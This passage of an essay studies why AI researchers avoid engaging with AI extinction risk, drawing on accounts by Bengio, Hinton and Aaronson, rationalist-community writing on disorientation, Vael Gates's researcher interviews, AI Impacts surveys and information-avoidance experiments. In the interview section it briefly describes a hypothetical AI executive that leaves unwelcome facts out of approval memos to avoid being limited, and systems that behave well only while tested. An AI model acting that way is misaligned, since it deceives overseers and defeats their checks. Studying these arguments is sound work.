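Aaronson felt he had principled reasons for this. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against opposition from mainstream scientists. He therefore argued that the best time to join a fringe topic is when you can foresee how it will become mainstream, as he had done with quantum computing as a teenager in the 1990s. He admitted that the argument might be self-serving.

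The rule makes sense for one scientist, but a field can't grow if everyone follows it. A subject becomes respectable partly because respected people join it, so somebody has to go first, as Christiano did. Caution about reputation could therefore slow alignment work even among people who don't fear the scenarios. It is less clear how much it did so in Aaronson's case, since he thinks he could have done little useful work much earlier.

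Hinton told an interviewer that he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about how it would affect Google's business, and that he couldn't do so while Google was paying him, Fortune reported. He also said publicly that Google had acted very responsibly. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reports that he left Google partly because he was 75. He may not have stayed silent for long, since he said that his views had switched "suddenly".

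Bengio sees a different problem among his students, many of whom seem to understand the danger and broadly agree with him, but then think about their careers, their families and the salary they need. When Wiblin objected that alignment work pays well by any normal standard, Bengio agreed but said it pays less than the alternatives. The students' anxiety surprises him because graduates from his group earned far less 10 or 15 years ago and worried less about it. He suspects that enormous salaries have become a mark of status that students feel they have to achieve.

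These students have thought about the scenarios and accepted them, but they don't go on to take up the work. Making the scenarios less frightening wouldn't change what the jobs pay. Pay probably explains less about the people who see no danger. Wiblin used to be most frustrated by people who seemed to be deceiving themselves because they owned shares in an AI company. He then noticed that many people with no such stake don't see a serious problem either.

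### What happens to people who engage

Bengio was extremely anxious when he first took the danger seriously, but he says that deciding to do something about it saved him from the anxiety. In January 2026, he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution.

The earlier arithmetic assumed that thinking about these scenarios causes a fixed amount of dread. If Bengio's experience is common, the amount depends on what a person can then do about them, so a good research problem would raise B and lower D together. But action doesn't help everyone. Wiblin, who has worried about AI for about 15 years, said in the same interview that he often feels drained and exasperated. He mainly blames the strain of dealing with people he sees as helping to create the danger and refusing to look at it.

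Salamon's 2019 answer about the purpose of CFAR gives the most complete list of what can go wrong after someone starts to take a Singularity scenario seriously. She grouped the confusions by the feature of the scenario that causes them.

| Feature of the scenario | Confusions Salamon had seen several times |
|---|---|
| The stakes are huge | May I still spend time or money on myself? Do ordinary moral rules still apply? How do I relax with friends? |
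| The future could take almost any form | Am I allowed to want humans to survive? Is anything good, or is suffering merely bad? |
| The neighbours don't believe it | Can I have a real conversation with my friends? Should I feel crazy? |
| The scales are vast | Should arguments that we live in a simulation affect how I treat an ordinary day? |
| Nobody can check the reasoning by proof, expert opinion or experiment | Should I take other strange beliefs seriously too? |

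Salamon gives the example of someone who goes to the beach with friends because it is on their to-do list as a way to prevent burnout. They used to enjoy these friends' company, but now the friends seem to be making meaningless noises. Salamon stresses that each of these confusions affects only a minority of the people who encounter the scenarios. People often have them at first and then get over them, and she thinks each comes from a mistake that can be fixed.

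Some of what Salamon calls disorientation would probably happen to conscientious people who had never heard of AI, because anyone who comes to believe that strangers will die unless they give up their comforts can end up in the same state. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, argues that people in rich countries should give up much of what they have to help the world's poorest. Somebody who replied to the list knew plenty of people, themselves included, who had done themselves some damage when young by taking Singer very seriously.

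Because the stakes are so large, some people fear that believing in these scenarios will oblige them to change their lives. Accounts by people who did come to believe give some idea of how often that fear comes true. Bengio changed the direction of his research. Aaronson, though, worked mostly from home in Texas, kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre, and planned to return to teaching after a year. He joked that he would save the galaxy if he could find a way, but had set his goals "slightly lower". His example might reassure researchers who stay away because they assume that believing would demand everything from them.

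People's confusion about the many forms the future could take can sound comical from outside. Some wonder whether they should fill the universe with copies of a single moment of a mouse's pleasure. Others can't picture what they would do with a whole universe and conclude that the future may be meaningless. Salamon suggests a simpler explanation for their reaction. They have had no practice wanting things on that scale because they have never handled anything nearly as large.

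Worrying about AI when the people around you don't should have become less of a problem since 2019. A student who worries about it can now tell sceptical parents that two Turing Award winners share the worry. The person who mentioned Singer also had the impression that the confusions were rarer among full-time staff at organisations concerned with such risks. Perhaps a belief is easier to live with when colleagues share it. But people may also have got over their confusions before they were hired, or the organisations may hire those who never had them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a study that follows the same people from before they were hired.

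Reasoning without any way to check it is the problem most directly relevant to research. An alignment researcher who starts accepting other strange beliefs could waste years or mislead colleagues. Engaging with the scenarios can therefore harm the field too.

### The dispute over the cause

Salamon's 2020 essay treats disorientation as something that could happen to anyone who weakens the habits that protect them from strange ideas. Kaj Sotala commented under the essay that he had suffered most of the disruptions she described but explained them differently. For instance, he had stopped believing he had a right to rest. But he had reasoned the same way when friends became suicidal and clung to him for help, because he couldn't see what right he had to rest when they were so much worse off.

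Sotala concluded that parts of his mind had believed he was worthless all along, and that ideas he met among rationalists gave those parts more evidence. Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts, calls the painful feelings a person is desperate to keep buried "exiles". Sotala thinks a demanding moral theory attracts people with such feelings because it seems to offer a way to end the guilt through enough effort, but the effort is never enough and the guilt returns. He had to reject some of his consequentialism, the view that only the results of an action matter morally, but he recovered more fully only when he dealt with the underlying feelings.

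If Sotala is right, people like him are more likely than others to be drawn to places like CFAR, which would distort what Salamon saw there. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 2,000 people start to take the scenarios seriously. Of these, 200 have the vulnerabilities Sotala describes, and 60% of them become disoriented, compared with 5% of the other 1,800. That makes 210 disoriented people (120 + 90), or about one in ten of the 2,000.

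Now suppose that half of the vulnerable people end up talking to CFAR, but only a tenth of the others do. CFAR meets 100 + 180 = 280 people, of whom 60 + 9 = 69 are disoriented, or about one in four. An honest observer there would report a risk of 25%, but the true risk is 10% overall and 5% for someone without the vulnerabilities. Many capable researchers who stay away after hearing such stories may be overestimating their own risk, though a few would be right to be careful.

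Ben Pace had a bad time too, but he draws a happier conclusion. At university he wanted to see only people who cared about risks to humanity's survival, and he couldn't relax with them either. For about six months, whenever he met somebody, he began by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and trying to work out which would be most useful to discuss. People found this exhausting. On his 20th birthday he gave ten friends a half-hour slideshow about his life plan. A week later he realised he had explained how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. He had picked an idea other people talked about, publishing machine learning papers, and it was a terrible choice for him.

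Pace calls these difficulties "transitional". When Salamon asked him why, he replied that his worries had felt like problems with a solution he could reach. For example, he had feared that his career depended on doing well at university, where he was a terrible student. He relaxed once he realised that people who already trusted him could help him find work he cared about, such as working on LessWrong. He thinks the whole process was well worth it. He formed stronger friendships than he had thought he could, and became much better at getting things done.

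Part of what helped Pace was the prospect of a job, which no mental technique could have given him. Someone who went through the same confusion without his contacts might have fared worse, and would be less likely to write about it on LessWrong.

The commenter rosehadshar describes leaving the subject and coming back to it. The account begins with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. After hearing a partner's arguments, rosehadshar felt they had to either say it didn't matter if more children died of malaria or admit defeat. It didn't occur to them that they could say they were unhappy with the conclusion and wouldn't change their mind yet. So they gave in, took a job they disliked, and did good works because they felt they should. They got out after reading D.H. Lawrence's novel *Women in Love*, which filled them with a sense that life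 was too short to be miserable.

CFAR later helped them, indirectly, to accept that they did want to make the world better, and they went to work on the long-term future. Then they tried to take that work more seriously, thinking that knowing the risks would protect them, but they became unhappy and exhausted again. They stopped caring for a while and treated the work as a nine-to-five job. They believe that pushing harder on either occasion would have harmed them much more.

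Warnings alone didn't protect rosehadshar, so a programme that mainly tells people about the dangers may not protect them either. Their story also suggests that avoidance doesn't always harm the field. They twice stopped thinking about what mattered most to them, and this may be why they were still working on it when they wrote.

Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that these people resemble religious converts. This fits rosehadshar and Sotala quite well, since both felt that an enormous new duty had crowded out everything else. Mowshowitz also points out that converts don't usually wonder why they should get up in the morning, because they find the answer in their religion. People who ask whether anything is worth wanting sound more like people who have lost their faith. Salamon's list contains both kinds. The converts' troubles come from the huge stakes, while the others' come from the endless range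 of possible futures, so the two may need different help.

Mowshowitz also says he had met many people who considered this disorientation proper and thought something had gone wrong with anyone who didn't share it. Members of such a group have a reason to stay disoriented. An outsider who avoids the subject because they don't want to become like its enthusiasts may have an accurate view of them.

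### A fear older than AI

Sotala blames old psychological wounds for the harm some people suffer when they take AI risk seriously. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 essay by someone who joined the rationalist community in 2011, uses a similar idea to explain why people become alarmed in the first place. The writer's parents had heard many predictions of catastrophe. When they were young, people told them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and later warnings concerned overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. The writer's father thought that people who can't face their own deaths see doom in the world instead.

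The writer offers a more elaborate version, in which nobody held a baby when it needed to be held, before it had any notion of other people. The pain has no object, so it affects how the whole world seems. As an adult, this person finds a real danger and describes it in the most terrible terms they can. Others with the same history agree that it is terrifying, which feels a little like being heard. But nobody has comforted them, so they have to describe the danger again and make it sound worse. According to *Consider chilling out in 2028*, conversations at rationalist parties in the 2010s regularly drifted towards horrors such as infinite torture, most of which were irrelevant at best.

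The writer accepts that AI poses a real problem and isn't sure this mechanism is at work at all, but admits it would be hard to disprove. They worry that the real danger keeps people from examining the old pain, because anyone who asks about the feeling seems to be belittling the danger.

On this account, dread attracts people to the subject. Wiblin, for example, told Bengio that he is often drawn to negative thoughts. If the field mostly attracts people like this, it may put off capable researchers who would happily work on the technical problems but find the company oppressive. The writer believes that the community's main strategy for about two decades has been to frighten people into acting. They argue that fear works when a house is burning but not when it is sinking slowly into quicksand, because nobody can stay alarmed for decades without wearing out.

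The theory fits Hinton and Bengio badly. They worked on neural networks for decades without much alarm, then became afraid within months of seeing what the new systems could do. An event in infancy can't explain that timing. It could better explain alarm that stays equally high whatever happens.

The writer proposes, roughly, that if January 2028 feels basically like mid-2025, people should pause and consider whether emotional work matters more than AI strategy. One commenter objects that most people they know with fairly short timelines think 2032 to 2037 is the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not surprise those people. The writer also admits they can't precisely define "basically like it does today". It would be fairer to ask people now how alarmed they are and what they expect to have happened by 2028. If their forecasts turn out wrong and their alarm doesn't fall, something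 other than the forecasts is probably sustaining it.

### The people who tell these stories

People who are still avoiding a subject rarely publish essays about avoiding it. Bengio, Hinton and Aaronson all eventually took the scenarios seriously, so their accounts describe avoidance or delay that a chatbot, a grandchild or a good research question could end. Researchers whom none of these would move may have different reasons. Three accounts are also no basis for estimating what share of capable people avoid the scenarios, because nobody knows how many others heard the same arguments and calmly rejected them.

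Memory is another difficulty with first-person accounts, as Bengio's repeated descriptions of the same events show. In 2023, he wrote that he had "believed the arguments" for dismissing the risk, including that human-level AI was a long way off. In 2026, he said that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that it was far in the future. He first described this belief as a mistake and later as a way of avoiding the issue. The later account may be more honest, since he had had three more years to examine himself. But he had also spent those years trying to persuade people who think as he once did, and his frustration with them may have changed how he sees his former self.

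The story has also become simpler. In the 2023 essay, his concern grew gradually over a winter and a spring, but by 2026 Pomeroy and Whiting were calling it a lightbulb moment, though an emotional one.

The narrators also have something at stake. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that develops his technical approach to AI safety, and he used the 80,000 Hours interview to ask researchers and donors to support it. He would find it easier to win over AI researchers who stay away for psychological reasons than those who have weighed his arguments and found them weak. Aaronson was answering critics of a decision he had just made, which may be why he makes his delay sound more principled than Bengio makes his.

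People sometimes tell Wiblin that he worries about AI because he has read too much science fiction. He finds this neither credible nor persuasive, so he doubts that sceptics will be persuaded when he says that they only want to feel good about their work. Bengio agreed that he has to answer sceptics' arguments one by one. He had first hoped that one of those arguments would reassure him, so he sought out people who thought AI would be fine and asked them why, but none of them convinced him.

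## What interviews and surveys of AI researchers show

Bengio, Hinton and Aaronson are well known, and each chose to explain himself in public. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had never taken a public position on AI risk. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended.

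Gates held these conversations months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when it was much easier to think of the danger as remote. They are dated but still useful, because Gates asked people for their reasons as well as their opinions.

### How Gates ran the interviews

In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) describes Zoom interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, for which the researchers were paid. The invitation described a study of productive researchers' views on AI. It included sample questions about AI's largest benefits and risks and about what people would like their colleagues to believe, but it didn't mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of those invited from conference lists agreed to talk, and thought this favoured friendly people who liked discussing their work, wanted to help or wanted the money.

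The vague invitation helps here, because it gave people who dread talking about extinction no particular reason to refuse. The sample can look very different when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was in the 40–60% range. When AI researchers were asked almost the same question in a 2023 survey, their median was 5%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend an event on the subject.

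Gates's interviewees had a median age of about 30. Thirty-eight were PhD students, and about two-thirds of all interviewees worked only in universities. Few had careers as long as Bengio's, so the interviews are a weak test of whether pride in decades of past work keeps researchers from thinking about transformative AI.

Gates began the discussion of advanced AI by reminding interviewees that deep learning had taken off in 2012 and had produced GPT-3 within ten years. Gates then asked whether, if the field kept attracting money and talent, AI systems would ever be general enough to replace all current human jobs, including those of chief executives and scientists, and if so, when.

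Gates then asked about two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to express all of those goals mathematically. The argument is close to Russell's about fixed objectives.

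The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down or limited. Suppose the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, and the humans want a one-page memo. The AI could win approval more often by leaving out whatever might make them say no. Gates stressed that this incentive requires no built-in survival instinct, which answers the objection LeCun had made publicly.

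An assistant then labelled the answers in the transcripts, with some help from Gates, and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the results. According to the report on the project, the labelling was "somewhat haphazard" and Gates didn't check all of it. The report also counts people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point, even if they also called it invalid. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid, so the shares below favour Gates's side.

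### What the researchers made of the arguments

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point. A similar share, 55 of 91, accepted the incentive argument.

Those who rejected the alignment argument gave ordinary reasons. Some expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. Others expected testing to catch mistakes before release, or thought alignment need not be perfect. Several pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the incentive argument were that designers would choose a better objective and that humans and other AI systems would provide oversight. One interviewee responded to worries about GPT-3 by saying it was incoherent.

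Any of these arguments could be an excuse, and some are weak. For instance, testing helps less if a system behaves well only while it is being tested. But someone who hadn't heard that counterargument would make the same argument.

Lack of exposure was common. *Interviews* reports that 76% of participants had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument, 30 hadn't heard of alignment before. These 30 accepted at least part of a stranger's case within the hour, so if they had stayed away from the subject until then, dread is an unlikely reason. However, some may have met the idea under another name, and it is easy to agree with a friendly interviewer.

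*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* covers only 11 of Gates's interviews, and almost half are with five recommended researchers who had thought about alignment far more than most. One reader commented that many AI researchers knew the arguments well and had often read at least part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gates replied that most people in the larger conference sample hadn't thought much about the world 50 or more years ahead. An outsider who knows only the field's prominent debaters could easily overestimate how much other researchers have thought about these questions.

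Responses also varied by field. About 70% of researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems to pursue a reward, accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 43% in computer vision. Vision researchers were also less likely to have heard of AI safety. The difference in acceptance is more likely to come from reinforcement-learning researchers having watched systems exploit badly chosen objectives than from vision researchers being more frightened of extinction. But each group had only 19 people, and Gates described the comparisons between fields as chaotic.

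Many thought advanced AI was distant. Three-quarters of the 97 said at some point that it would arrive eventually. Within that group, 32% expected it in the next 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. Of the 30 people who said at any point that it would never happen, nine also gave a date. In the four of those nine transcripts that the project checked, the "never" came first. These people were apparently working out what they thought as they spoke, rather than holding a firm view that Gates had to overcome.

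### Who would work on it

Gates also asked people whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, 13 were interested with some reservation, and 35 said no (Gates, 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). The other 46 gave no usable answer, mostly because Gates didn't ask them. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, to avoid frustrating them.

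The counts in this table come from the project's published percentages. They leave out two people who didn't respond to the alignment argument.

| | Already working on it | Interested | Declined | Not asked, or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alignment argument (55) | 3 | 9 | 25 | 18 |
| Did not accept it (40) | 0 | 4 | 9 | 27 |

Among those who answered both questions, 12 of the 37 people who accepted the argument that advanced AI could be dangerously misaligned (about 32%) were interested in working on the problem or already involved, compared with 4 of the 13 who didn't accept it (about 31%). Accepting the argument therefore seems to have made no difference. But the comparison probably overstates sceptics' interest, since Gates mostly asked the more receptive ones. If everyone Gates didn't ask would have refused, the figures would be 22% for those who accepted the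 argument and 10% for sceptics. Even then, most people who accepted the argument had not agreed to work on the problem.

The main reasons people gave for declining were practical. They had other research priorities, interests and skills, or a job that left no room for the work. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first. Others didn't feel close enough to the forefront of AI research to be useful. Almost all the people who were interested said they would need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive.

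Gates came to suspect that interviewees had misunderstood the question and were considering whether they had enough freedom to add a project that fit their understanding of alignment and related to their current research. Some thought that alignment meant ethics in general. Gates concluded that people who want to recruit researchers should offer them concrete problems close to their existing work. Aaronson had asked for much the same thing before he joined OpenAI.

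Many interviewees also assumed that companies, governments or society as a whole would bring in whatever rules and safeguards were needed. This belief is comforting and could be a way of avoiding the subject. But people assume the same about most dangers outside their own job, such as unsafe bridges, and they are usually right. A simple test would be to tell interviewees how few people work on alignment and see whether they become interested or find another reason not to engage.

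### Six months later

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the participants asking permission to share their transcripts. The email also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to take any new actions at work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 reported a lasting effect and 12 reported a new action.

If these effects are real, they are large for a conversation of under an hour. But Gates had no comparison group of researchers who hadn't been interviewed, and participants didn't have to explain a yes, so a person could have given one just to be kind to Gates. Some participants did add comments, which persuaded Gates that the answers about beliefs meant something to many of them.

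About 60% of the people who had not accepted Gates's alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 45% of those who had. Someone determined to avoid the subject would probably not say months later that a conversation about it had changed their beliefs, so at least some of those who rejected the argument were engaging with it.

All 12 people who reported a new action had either turned down alignment work or given no answer about it. Of the 28 decliners who replied to the email, 7 (25%) reported one. None of the 11 interested people who replied did. If they had been as likely to report one as the decliners, there would have been about a 4% chance of this result (0.75^11).

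The sample is too small to conclude that interest makes people less likely to act, but saying "I might be interested" clearly wasn't much of a commitment. Gates suggested that a new action might mean involving a colleague, which people can do without changing their own research. The interested people may have been waiting for a suitable project that nobody offered them. They may also have found reasons to put the matter off, which would be a form of avoidance that a single interview can't detect.

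Gates then spent more than 40 hours looking for ways to predict whom the interviews would affect. Neither people's forecasts of when AGI would arrive nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview had a meaningful effect. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their mind, which had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect later. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had changed their mind.

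If established researchers have the most to lose by accepting the argument, as Bengio's story suggests, they should reject it more often. In Gates's sample, those who rejected the two arguments had lower h-indices on average, meaning they had fewer heavily cited papers. People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The h-index made no difference to who would work on alignment. This counts a little against the idea that success makes people avoid the subject, though Gates tested many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, and some would look meaningful by chance.

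### What later surveys add

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the fourth survey, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, describes the results. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (about 10%), of which it kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

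The survey asks when there will be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
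| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

In the last column, the figures for 2016 and 2022 come from a question about "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction, while those for 2023 and 2024 come from a question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

Over eight years, the typical researcher's forecast for human-level machines moved from 45 years away to 18. Most of Gates's interviewees could see the problem as one for their grandchildren's generation, but a 30-year-old researcher who accepts the 2042 date expects such machines in mid-career. Saying that the problem is far off is therefore a much weaker excuse for not engaging with it, and also a weaker reason for researchers who sincerely believe it.

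Timelines were even shorter in a more recent poll of 103 AI researchers, which the news outlet Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a less demanding definition than AI Impacts'. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and only 8% found it not at all plausible.

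Almost four in ten of those researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half would slow or stop it, apparently based on the same poll. A sample of 103 is too small for precise figures, but these researchers do seem able to mention the danger.

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' larger sample was split almost evenly on what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster than now, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. But 72% wanted more or much more work on AI safety. Gates's interviews showed that wanting others to do more safety research doesn't necessarily mean being willing to do it oneself.

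AI researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. As Portfolio points out, a person can believe that a disaster has a significant chance of happening and still worry more about something else day to day.

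Even specialists in AI risk disagree about which risks to prioritize. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. A researcher who works on cyberattacks and never mentions extinction may therefore be prioritizing a different problem rather than avoiding the subject.

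### What a probability on a survey means

In the third AI Impacts survey, published in January 2024, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity was 5%, but their answers varied widely. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. News stories reported the 5% figure as a belief that researchers shared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was one of the critical responses.

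The more important dispute for understanding avoidance is whether the individual numbers express beliefs at all. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, Rob Bensinger suggests that many researchers have not thought much about the question. If so, a researcher who writes "5%" may mean only that the outcome is unlikely but possible, and may never think about the number again.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace rejects the criticism that the surveys' result depends on one odd question. Everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other, so the wording had some effect but didn't create the basic result. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. *What do ML researchers think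 about AI in 2022?* reports that another team got a median of 2% with a similar question.

Consistent answers don't prove that people have thought hard, because someone who has never considered the matter can give a small round number to every version of the question. The median's rise from 5% to 10% in 2024 may also overstate how much opinion changed, since the mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When most answers are round numbers, the median can jump from one to the next because a few people near the middle changed their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%.

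Forecasts of when AI will arrive show more clearly that many researchers' views are unsettled. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made up of tasks. But the 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of automating every occupation by 2098, 56 years after the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. The survey report gives no definite reason for the gap, though differences in definition may explain some of it. Researchers with a worked-out picture of the future would probably not put two such similar events half a century apart.

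*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports mixed expectations among researchers surveyed in 2023. Good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, but 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These views are consistent, though someone who truly believed that a plane had a 5% chance of crashing would not board it. The optimists may believe their estimates in a weaker sense, or they may think that nobody has offered them a way to avoid the risk.

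Gates's interviews support Bensinger's reading better than any survey can, because they record what happened when people did think about AGI. Many interviewees had no prepared view, and those who hadn't considered AGI before seemed more likely to revise their estimates as they talked. We would expect this from people who had never thought about the question, whereas people who were avoiding it would probably resist, change the subject or become upset.

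The survey results make it less likely that many researchers protect themselves from a frightening outcome by refusing to believe it is possible, since about half of the 2024 respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. If these respondents don't work on alignment, it isn't because they can't acknowledge the danger on a survey. They could still be avoiding the subject in the way Bengio did, because a survey that asks only for a probability would not have detected his avoidance.

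### How much of this is avoidance

The stated reasons can be sorted by the kinds of non-engagement described at the start, although some of them fit badly.

| Reason for not engaging | What the interviews and surveys contain |
|---|---|
| Never heard the idea | 59% of Gates's participants hadn't heard of AI alignment; most hadn't thought much about the distant future |
| Thinks about it but keeps quiet | Few direct signs; 18 of the 41 people asked how they would change colleagues' views wanted them to care more about ethics or safety |
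| Considered it and disagreed | 40 of 95 never accepted the alignment argument, though many had only just heard it |
| Accepts it but sees nothing useful to do | Many decliners lacked the skills, position or freedom; interested people wanted a specific problem |
| Avoids it because of how it would feel | Not among the main reasons that Gates reports |

The most common reason for declining was having other work to do, which isn't quite the same as thinking the problem intractable. A biologist may accept that earthquakes are dangerous, feel calm about them, and still prefer biology. In the earlier arithmetic, a researcher who declines for this reason has a low B, because alignment work would bring them less than their current work does, and reducing their dread wouldn't change that.

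The last row shouldn't be read as zero, because Gates wasn't looking for avoidance. Gates asked people whether an argument was valid and whether they would work on the problem, and they could answer both questions without mentioning how they felt. Few would tell a stranger on a recorded call that they were too frightened to think about something, especially when "I work on computer vision" is also true and less embarrassing to say. Others may not know that fear affected them, since Bengio took years to decide that it had affected him.

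Gates's interviews may contain the least evidence about the people most likely to be avoiding the subject of transformative AI. Irritation is one of the few outward signs of avoidance, but when people seemed frustrated, Gates tended not to ask whether they had changed their minds. Gates also skipped the question about working on alignment, partly to avoid causing frustration. This was considerate and probably made the conversations better.

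Twenty-five people, about a quarter of the sample, accepted the alignment argument but declined to work on alignment. They are the most plausible cases of avoidance, but most gave no sign of fear, so the number who were avoiding the subject could be close to zero. The total across the sample could also exceed 25, because a frightened person could have rejected the argument or never reached the question.

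A survey that announces its subject can undercount people who avoid that subject, because they can refuse to take part. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 researchers are avoiders. If 2% of them and 10% of the others respond, the survey will get 6 responses from avoiders and 70 from everyone else. Avoiders would then make up 8% of the sample, though they are 30% of the population. AI Impacts checked for differences in who took part in its 2023 survey and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But such a check can only compare people by characteristics that researchers can look up for those who never replied, and dread of the subject isn't one of them.

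Gates's follow-up weakly suggests that few participants found the subject unbearable, since 95% of those contacted replied even though they all knew by then what Gates wanted to talk about. But answering three yes-or-no questions takes less than a minute and doesn't require anyone to think about extinction. Gates also had resources for interviewees to read afterwards. A record of who opened them, compared with who had accepted the argument, would have been better evidence of avoidance than any reason people gave for saying no.

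## Experiments on avoiding unwelcome information

Gates had to rely mostly on the reasons people gave for staying away from alignment. Researchers who study information avoidance can instead offer people information and watch whether they take it. Most have worked with medical tests and investment accounts, where it is easier to show that the information is useful.

### Ruling out indifference

*Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* describes the difficulty of knowing why people decline information, in two studies that gave people a real chance to learn their risk of prediabetes. Some who declined may have felt threatened, but others may have correctly judged that their risk was low, or had no time.

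In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff (2016) offered 194 people, mostly students, tests for the two types of herpes simplex virus. HSV-1 is the milder type, and 93% of the participants thought HSV-2 was worse. The experiment removed most reasons for declining other than not wanting to know the result. The results were confidential, and declining cost $10. Declining didn't spare anyone the needle either. According to WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014), the experimenters drew blood from everybody and poured the blood of those who declined down the sink in front of them.

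Thirteen people (6.7%) gave up $10 to avoid a test for the herpes virus HSV-1, and 23 (11.9%) did so to avoid the HSV-2 test. The paper's abstract reports a larger difference, with people three times more likely to avoid the HSV-2 test. That ratio apparently comes from the half of participants who made their herpes testing choices before a separate lottery experiment. The smaller difference in the full sample is safer to use.

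On average, participants thought they had a 34% chance of carrying HSV-1 and a 10% chance of carrying HSV-2, yet more of them paid to avoid the HSV-2 test. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the greater dread (D) of HSV-2 seems to have outweighed its lower probability (p).

Far more people paid to find out. When the default was $10 and no test, 44 people gave up the $10 to get the HSV-1 test and 49 to get the HSV-2 test. HSV-2 is the more serious disease, which drew some people to its test and put others off. Among the 54 people keen to be tested, 35% gave up $10 to get the HSV-2 test instead of the HSV-1 test, and 7% did the reverse. Among the 21 avoiders, 62% gave up $10 to get the HSV-1 test instead of the HSV-2 test, and 14% did the reverse.

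Ganguly and Tasoff also asked everyone whether they would like to know if they had herpes. Of the 25 people who had paid to stay ignorant and answered this question, 15 said yes. They may have liked the idea of knowing until they had to choose, or they may have misunderstood the choice. Either way, a questionnaire alone would have missed most of this group. Nine of the ten who said no mentioned unnecessary stress or anxiety, but five also worried that other people would find out, so the design didn't completely separate dread from concern about reputation.

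In the lottery experiment, each person had two envelopes, one with a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10% chance of containing $100. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014), they would open both about half an hour later anyway, so looking early was useless. Yet 43% paid 50 cents to open the $100 envelope early, compared with 17% for the $10 envelope. People wanted the information more when it was more pleasant to think about.

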